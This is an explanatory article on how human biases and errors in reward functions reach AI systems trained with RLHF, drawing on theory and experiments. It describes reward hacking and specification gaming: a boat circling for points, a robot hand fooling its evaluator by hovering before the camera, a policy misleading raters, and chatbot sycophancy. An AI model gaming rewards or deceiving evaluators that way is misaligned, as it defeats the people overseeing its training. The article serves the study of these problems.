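# How errors in reward functions pass human biases to advanced AI systems

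## What a reward function is and how a human bias can enter it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, such as a move in a game, a turn of a steering wheel, or an answer to a question. A rule called the reward function gives the result a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make results with high rewards more likely. The policy is the system itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for each input. For example, a chatbot's policy might at first give a rude reply to some question a probability of one in ten. If the reward function scores rude replies low, training lowers that probability.

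The reward stands in for what people want. People also create it, by writing the scoring rule, producing the records it draws on, or judging the outputs themselves. A systematic bias in any of this work can enter the reward, and training the system to increase that reward can pass the bias on to it. The evidence is uneven on how often this happens, how much training strengthens the bias, and how much of the bias in AI systems comes from elsewhere.

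### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a reward function for most of what people ask of a language model, just as there is no formula for a good poem. Developers get round this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the method relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained this way and the predecessor of ChatGPT.

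The researchers started with GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, and trained it to imitate answers that hired contractors had written. This produced their base model, the model before the feedback stage. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the base model's answers, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Such comparisons are called preference data, and the people who make them are called raters.

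*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives a typical pair of answers. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts an apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The apology is preferred, and the tutorial credits it with "human values of politeness and professionalism". Most people would probably agree. But the data record only the choice, so they don't show how much of it was due to the answer's usefulness and how much to a norm about how students should address professors.

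The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a second neural network, usually built out of a language model, that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

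If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the chance that a person chooses A over B is about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Zeng and colleagues note that the data do not in general determine a single reward function unless someone fixes the reward of a reference answer. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

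The formula also works in reverse, turning raters' choices into a gap between scores. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60 times in 100. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, in favour of the longer answer. Raters who chose at random would split evenly and create no gap. Random error makes scores less sharp, but a bias that raters share stays in the data however many comparisons they make.

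Last comes training the policy against the reward model. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, added a penalty for moving too far from the base model, and Ouyang and colleagues kept it. Training then tries to maximise

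$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{base model})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, and β sets the price of moving. With a high β the policy stays near the base model almost regardless of the scores. With a low β it can go a long way in search of reward.

The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward, but it also preserves what the base model learned from the web. Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests of stereotyping. So a bias in a finished system is not by itself evidence of a bias in the reward.

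RLHF is now one of several training stages. In the sequence Lambert describes, models imitate example answers, then train on preferences, then train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right. AI models also supply many of the judgements that once came from people. Lambert says leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know how much human and AI feedback goes into the newest models.

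### A loophole with no human bias in it

A reward function can go badly wrong even when nobody is prejudiced or misjudges quality. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, a system that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

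In this case the game score was the proxy reward, which is the reward used in training. The true reward would have captured what the researchers wanted, which had to do with finishing the race. Reward misspecification is any gap between the two. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward but fails to do what was wanted. Misspecification is a fault in the reward, and a weak enough policy may never encounter it. A biased reward can also cause harm without any hacking, because the policy may learn to give raters what they chose.

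Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, raised this worry before today's AI systems existed. He had watched checkers programs learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a similar machine that learned to direct a war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its makers had better be sure they have given it the aim they truly want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

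*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a research agenda, with a fictional office-cleaning robot as the running example. A robot rewarded for an office free of visible mess might disable its own vision, because the objective is wrong. The paper separately treats the case where the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask every owner about every object. RLHF largely faces this second difficulty. People can judge only a limited number of outputs, so a reward model learns from those judgements and applies them, including any faults, to millions more.

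By 2020 researchers at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object while a human evaluator judged its attempts on a screen. The hand learned to exploit a loophole in the evaluator's view of the scene by hovering between the camera and the object, so that it looked as though it was grasping.

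### Three things that "human bias" can mean

The evaluator who was fooled by the hovering hand made a mistake that almost anyone would have made from the same camera angle. Most people mean something quite different by bias, and the literature uses the word loosely, so it helps to separate its meanings. All of them involve a systematic skew in human judgement or conduct.

The bias may be an error of reasoning, as when a rater takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, or judges a whole answer by its opening lines, which Lambert lists as prefix bias. It may be a social prejudice, as when a rater scores the same advice lower because it is in a dialect he looks down on. Or it may come from treating one group's values as everyone's. For example, raters from one country might agree closely on how blunt a doctor should be with a dying patient, and a developer might then assume that people everywhere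 share their view.

Factual errors, prejudices and group values call for different kinds of correction. A rater who has rewarded a confident falsehood will usually change her rating once she sees the facts. A prejudiced rater may stand by his, so the people harmed by his prejudice have to raise the objection. When the bias comes from a group's values, every rater may have accurately reported what she thinks is good, and any mistake was made by whoever decided that asking only that group was enough.

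### Four routes into the reward

A bias can enter a reward function even when nobody has rated anything. The designer picks a quantity that is easy to record, and that quantity reflects the behavior of the people and institutions that produced it. For example, a hospital algorithm used past spending on patients as a measure of how much care they needed. For chatbots, Lambert mentions page-view time and repeated questions as measurements that developers may adopt without asking how they will interact with later training. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a company might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what the users want.

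Ratings are the second route and the most studied. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the ways ratings fail. Raters get tired and bored. Many are paid per item, so they have a reason to hurry. Some hold harmful opinions, and some hand the work to a chatbot. Raters can also make the same mistakes, which matters greatly because only shared tendencies skew a reward. The survey cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

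Casper and colleagues divide the problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. The tractable problems include harmful opinions among raters, unrepresentative selection of raters, and simple mistakes caused by haste, inattention or cognitive bias. The fundamental problems include tasks that are too hard for people to judge and the fact that people can be misled, so that a policy can earn approval it doesn't deserve. They say the distinction is not sharp, and it rests on their judgement of the literature rather than on an experiment. If it is roughly right, better practice could remove much of the bias in ratings, and the harder long-term problem is output that people cannot judge well or that misleads them. They also note an advantage that critics of RLHF sometimes leave out, which is that people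 can convey a goal without writing a formula for it, so RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written proxies like the one in CoastRunners.

The wording of instructions to raters can also introduce a bias. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would very likely explode, but InstructGPT answered that there was no way to accurately predict the result and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the uncertain factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they instructed raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score such answers higher.

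A human bias can also enter the reward when no human rates the answers. A rubric is a set of written grading instructions that an AI judge follows. In the set-up that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a weighted combination of the marks becomes the reward. Developers use rubrics for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that these tasks have no ground truth to check an answer against and that the score is only a fixed proxy for quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) views rubrics favorably overall because they spell out complicated aims, and it attributes much reward hacking to squeezing such aims into a single number.

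Another advantage of written criteria is that anyone can read them, whereas a rater's hunch leaves no text to inspect. The drawback is that one person's phrasing then applies to every output the policy produces. Using better models to grade the same answers against the same rubric can expose misreadings of a criterion, but it can't reveal that the criterion itself was wrong.

Finally, bias can enter through the choice of whom to ask. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgements, wrote the guidelines they followed, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most comparisons had a single rater. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waitlist that it had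 started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues disclose all of this and don't claim that these were the right people to ask.

The InstructGPT paper also gives some evidence that using a narrow group of raters did less harm than one might fear. A separate set of raters, who had not been screened or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the raters predicted the preferences of the rest with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. These results suggest that there was little overfitting to particular individuals, but they are much weaker evidence about the wider public, because the new raters came from the same agencies as the old ones.

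### Whether a faithful copy of the raters is in error

Those accuracy figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which two raters in the same work agreed with each other. The reward model imitated its raters well, so one can fairly ask whether such a reward is misspecified at all.

The usual mathematics of RLHF makes it easy to miss how human bias can enter a reward function. Casper and colleagues describe a formal model with one human, whose desires are consistent with some reward function and whose feedback depends on those desires plus random noise. If that were true, enough feedback would reveal the desires. But the training signal is approval, and a policy can exploit any difference between what is good and what people evaluate positively. Lambert connects this to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". A record of choices is a fact about what some people picked in a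 paid job, and the way the options were displayed on screen can change what they picked.

A reward function can accurately reflect raters' choices and still be wrong about what those raters would endorse if they had the facts and time to think. For errors of reasoning, a workable test is to point out the mistake and ask the raters again. This may not work for prejudice, since some people reflect at length and keep their prejudices. Calling the reward wrong in that case means appealing to a standard other than the raters' own views, such as the interests of the people affected, the law, or a policy the developer has published. Such an appeal is legitimate, but it should be stated openly, because somebody chose the standard by which the reward counts as biased.

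Group values are harder still. Ouyang and colleagues hold that no one can train a system that fits everyone's preferences at once, and if so, there may be no single true reward to fall short of. Lambert cites some behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist in the sense that measurement requires. Misspecification still has meaning where values are involved, because a reward that puts confident falsehoods above hesitant truths fails by almost anyone's standard, including that of the raters who produced it. But many other disputes over "biased" rewards are about whose judgement should count, and a better-fitting reward model will not settle those.

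### From judgement to behaviour

A bias in people's judgement or conduct reaches an AI system through the reward only if several things happen in order. The bias must enter the data, and the reward must pick it up from there. Optimisation must then move the policy towards outputs that the bias favours, and the policy must keep producing such outputs in new situations that no rater has looked at. Any of these steps can fail. Raters' biases may differ and cancel out, the reward model may miss a faint pattern, the penalty for departing from the base model may hold the policy close to it, or the behaviour may appear only on prompts that resemble the training data.

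No single kind of study covers every step from human raters' biases to the reward model to the behaviour of the trained AI. Researchers can study raters by showing them answers that differ in one feature and counting their choices, but this doesn't show what a model trained on those choices would do. Auditors can compare a reward model's scores on matched pairs of answers. This can establish that the model favours a feature but not why, because a reward model starts out as a language model and may have learned the preference from web text. Controlled training experiments come closest to showing cause and effect between reward and behaviour, since the experimenter can change the reward and hold everything else fixed. However, a bias that someone plants on purpose may be cruder than the ones raters actually have.

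Cases from deployed systems show behaviour in real use, where it matters, but the cause is usually hard to identify. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and add that the exact cause remains unclear. They suspect the selection of raters, but the guidelines and prompts also affected the training. Mathematical work can prove what follows from an assumption about how people err, but it leaves open whether people err that way. Attempts to correct a bias are informative even when they fail. If correcting the ratings removes a behaviour, the ratings were at least part of the cause. If the behaviour survives, it probably came from the base model or another part of the training.

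## What theory says about inferring goals from biased people

The Bradley–Terry formula treats a rater as "noisily rational", meaning that she tends to pick the answer with the higher reward and errs only at random. A reward model fitted with it therefore cannot distinguish a consistent error from a preference. There is a proof that data alone are not enough to work out how people err and then subtract the error.

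### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a medical question. One is confident, and the other admits some doubt. She picks the confident one, as she nearly always does. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | She picks what she wants most | Confident answers |
| Accurate answers | She mistakes confidence for accuracy | Accurate answers |
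| Answers that admit doubt | She always picks what she wants least | Answers that admit doubt |

The last explanation is absurd, but it predicts her choice as well as the others do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is the rule that turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair of p and R fits her observed behaviour π whenever p(R) = π. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

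More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Showing the rater her mistake and asking her again only produces more behaviour, which could still be explained by saying that she wants confident answers until she sees the facts and different ones afterwards. It is reasonable to treat her informed choice as the better guide to what she wants, but that judgement can't be drawn from her choices alone.

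Even flawless choices leave some ambiguity about what a person wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that an expert's behaviour determines her reward only up to a bonus for each situation, which she gains on entering it and loses on leaving. These bonuses are fairly harmless because they don't change which actions are best for her. Ambiguity about how a person errs is much worse, because it leaves open whether she wants something or its opposite.

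### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this approach would work for inferring goals from biased people. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour has to reproduce it, so the explanation's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to that shortest program gives three different explanations. The first assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and has her pick the highest reward. This makes her perfectly rational, and she wants exactly what she does, mistakes included. The second puts a minus sign in front of the reward and has her pick the lowest, which makes her perfectly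 anti-rational. The third sets the reward to zero everywhere and runs the program unchanged, so she wants nothing. All three are close to the shortest explanations possible.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they note that program length depends on the programming language. But a related result doesn't need the conjecture. If we start with any account of human goals and errors that a panel of psychologists would accept, and reverse both the goals and the way people pursue them, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish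 a good account of what people want from its exact opposite.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system would need some too.

Looking inside the person's head might help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confident manner. An observer who could read her brain's decision procedure could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but would first have to know which part of her brain represented the cards.

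The proof relies on some strange planners, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that some ordinary biases are no easier to detect. It models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user notices every success but counts half of the failures as successes. She then experiences success rates of 90% and 70%. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed 90% and 70% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs and follows the same rule for choosing, behaves in exactly the same way, so the observer can do no better than guess which user he is watching.

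The observer can do better by interfering. If he makes the chosen option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user who was already nearly certain and has a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works for that kind of bias, though it can fail for fixed misperceptions. It also requires the observer to know in advance what form the bias would take.

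### What a slightly wrong model of people costs

In practice, researchers assume a model of how people choose and accept that it will be a bit wrong, so the effect of small errors matters a great deal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this effect in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward from watching people act.

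The first result from Hong and colleagues is discouraging because even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This holds for any task in which actions vary continuously, such as steering, and for any set of observed actions. However small the allowed error, there is a possible human for whom the model stays within it in every situation, yet the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards is more than half the largest possible. They construct this human by changing the probabilities of actions only in tiny intervals around the observed ones, and they point out that real people are unlikely to be biased at exactly those points.

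Their second result is a guarantee that holds under a condition. Let θ* be the true setting of the reward and θ̃ the inferred one. Then

$$\text{average of } \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL}(\text{true human}, \text{assumed human})$$

where KL is the same measure as in the RLHF penalty, and c is a constant that comes from the condition. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

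The condition is that people's choices are strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that if the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against every possible setting of the reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount c, so it can have only one peak. A small mistake in the human model then moves the peak only slightly. If there were two peaks of similar height, a small mistake could make the far one higher, and the inferred reward would jump. When c is close to zero, the curve is nearly flat and the guarantee is weak.

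Hong and colleagues give an intuitive version of the condition. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. Many people would satisfy this, but someone who avoids chocolate because she likes it too much would not. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

Their experiments gave fairly hopeful results. In one, ten people flew a simulated lunar lander, and the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human. They then inferred the pad's position using a range of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The inferences were more accurate when the model was closer to the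 real players, and small modelling errors never made them disastrously wrong.

This is good evidence that better models of people are worth having, but the unknown reward was a single number and the task was a game. The guarantee also assumes that a correct human model would pick out one true reward, so it doesn't address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong by more than a chosen amount.

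### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes she overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias, and they try to learn the bias from data instead.

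Because of the impossibility result, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the system knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In its experiments, a neural network learned to imitate the planning of simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. The network was then used to infer what those people wanted. The inferred goals were scored by the share of the maximum possible reward that a system would earn by pursuing them.

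Systems that learned the bias scored 89.5% on average when they knew some of the goals, and 86.4% when they assumed people were near-optimal. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed a noisily rational person and 67.0% when it assumed a perfect one. However, neural networks plan imprecisely. An exact planning program that assumed near-optimal people beat the learned planners for all six types of simulated people who made no random errors, though its score fell to about 9% for two of the noisy types. Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks' imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

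Removing the assumption of near-optimality lowered the score to 2.6%, but it improved predictions of what people would do. The version without the assumption predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that kept it. So a system can get better at predicting people while learning almost nothing about what they want, as the impossibility theorem would suggest. Accuracy in predicting raters' choices is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has captured their goals.

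Economists face a similar trade-off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if an observer already knows the reward, say 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, he can work out what the players believe. If he instead assumes their beliefs are correct, he can work out much of the reward. Without a restriction like these, he can't recover both the reward and the beliefs.

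### What the person noticed and believed

A choice reveals what someone prefers only relative to the alternatives. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

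"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" examines what happens when a robot infers a person's goals from her choices but is wrong about which options she had. The paper sorts these mistakes by whether the person had the best option and by how the robot's list of options overlapped with hers, and tests them with simulated people crossing grids with patches of lava. Some mistakes did no harm on average. The worst results came when the person lacked the best option and each list contained options missing from the other. Average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the person also lacked the best option but the robot's list included everything on hers.

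A person choosing between two terrible routes takes the one with slightly less lava. If a robot wrongly assumes that she had several good routes instead of the other terrible one, her choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that she likes lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options. They drew most of the lists of options at random, so their experiments don't show how common the worst case is in real life.

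Even in RLHF, where the rater sees both answers on the screen, the options she compares may not be known. If she reads only the opening lines, she compares two openings, but the reward model is trained as if she had compared two whole answers.

Raters' beliefs about the AI system can mislead in a similar way. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly. If a rater prefers it because she thinks the car does, training may teach the car to take the cliff road even if it is a mediocre driver.

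They tested whether such beliefs affect ratings by showing people a video of a self-driving car that drove either well or badly. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the bad driving chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

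In a separate simulation, correct beliefs about the system usually gave the best results. But when the system made a random move 10% of the time, simulated raters who thought it never did so produced a better policy than raters who knew the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour as training goes on.

### Pooling raters who want different things

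RLHF usually pools choices from many people, which loses information even if nobody makes a mistake. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information hidden context. This is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and each of them would be better off with it by 1 unit. The other 40% prefer B, and each would be better off with B by 5 units. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives A a lead of about 0.41. But the average benefit of A over B is

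$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

so B is better by 1.4 units per person. The reward model would give A the same lead if the minority stood to lose 500 units each, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers and not by how much.

Random error in raters' choices reveals some of the strength of their preferences. If these raters chose noisily, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would pick B more than 99% of the time. B would then win about 56% of all comparisons. The reward model would correctly score B higher than A, but by only 0.24 instead of 1.4.

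Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the standard method ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating each of the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Pooling ranks answers by average benefit when the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, but it can fail when a minority cares strongly about one particular thing.

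Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This saves the majority a little time but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college. A broader pool of raters would change the percentage who prefer each answer, but the comparisons still wouldn't record how much the choice matters to each person.

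Average benefit isn't obviously the right standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters would also have an incentive to exaggerate if the strength of their preferences counted, though Borda count already gives them reasons to misreport. And saying that one person's loss is five times another's gain requires a common scale, which no record of choices provides.

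A reward model can at least show where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot into causing harm. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This works well when one group has good reason to object, but it also gives a near-veto to any group that strongly dislikes an answer.

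### Who supplies the missing assumptions

An AI system can infer goals from biased people if someone tells it enough about how they err, what they want in some cases, which options they considered, what they believed, and how to weigh one person against another. Some of this is factual. Psychologists can measure how people misjudge probabilities, and developers can record which parts of an answer a rater read and ask what she believed about the system. But measuring an error requires a standard of what is correct, and measurement can't settle how much each person's preferences should count.

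Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) apply such assumptions in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They had an AI judge estimate whether each human choice reflected a known reasoning error, and gave suspect choices less weight in training. One such error is thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated raters who made errors like this three times out of four. A model trained on all the choices with equal weight gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the model trained with the judge's weights.

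The method worked only where the judge could detect the error. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for 21 types of error that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for four types on which it did little better than chance. For some types the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and the researchers corrected them using 20 labelled examples of each type. The assumptions therefore came from the people who wrote the test questions and their answers, the company that trained the judge, and the researchers who decided when to correct its verdicts.

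Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI model decide that people's choices don't reflect what they want. They defend their method by limiting it to errors that psychologists have studied for decades. This defence is strong for errors of probability, because the right answer can be calculated. Stereotyping has no such mathematical answer, but they left it out of their tests because they consider it a social bias and not a cognitive one.

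## Why optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward

Suppose a reward model scores agreeable answers slightly too high. A chatbot trained on its scores may end up agreeing with users far too often, because training keeps pushing it towards higher scores until the developer stops training or the penalty for diverging from the base model offsets any further gain. How far the chatbot's behaviour shifts depends on the size of the bias, the strength of the training and how the base model already behaves.

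### When raising a proxy reward is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when training on a proxy reward could make behaviour worse. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher average proxy reward than another policy but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

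"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

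This safety disappears if the robot can act at random, as language models do when they pick their outputs. A robot that cleans the attic on a random one day in ten and otherwise does nothing has a higher proxy reward than one that cleans only the kitchen but does so every day (0.1 against 0). But the owner is much better off with the second robot.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same average reward. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, where the weights are how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore works like a compass direction. If the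 true reward is distance travelled north and the proxy is distance travelled north-east, a step to the east-south-east raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, however slightly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again by comparing the directions in which the two rewards rise.

A proxy can still be hacked when the choice is limited to policies that are close to the best under it, because those policies also have small variations. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies come from a finite list, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their result lacked, which rules out a rare special case.

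So any human bias that changes how a reward ranks policies makes the reward hackable, but so would almost any other mistake. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because solving climate change would earn nothing under it, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

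*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the base model. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what a developer would worry about, but it can miss a growing bias, because a chatbot could become more sycophantic and still be better overall than its base model.

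### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that leave out something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes. People always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward includes only some of the attributes, and a system optimises it indefinitely.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

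Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The total is 16. Optimising the proxy helps at first, and when all four attributes reach 5 the total is 20. Further optimisation raises the proxy until it peaks, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

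Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little further, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score higher.

They also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof assumes that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute are usually enough to ensure this. The proof takes the state with the highest proxy reward among those people would tolerate. From there, the system can still raise the proxy by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute, so optimisation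 eventually leads to a state people would not tolerate.

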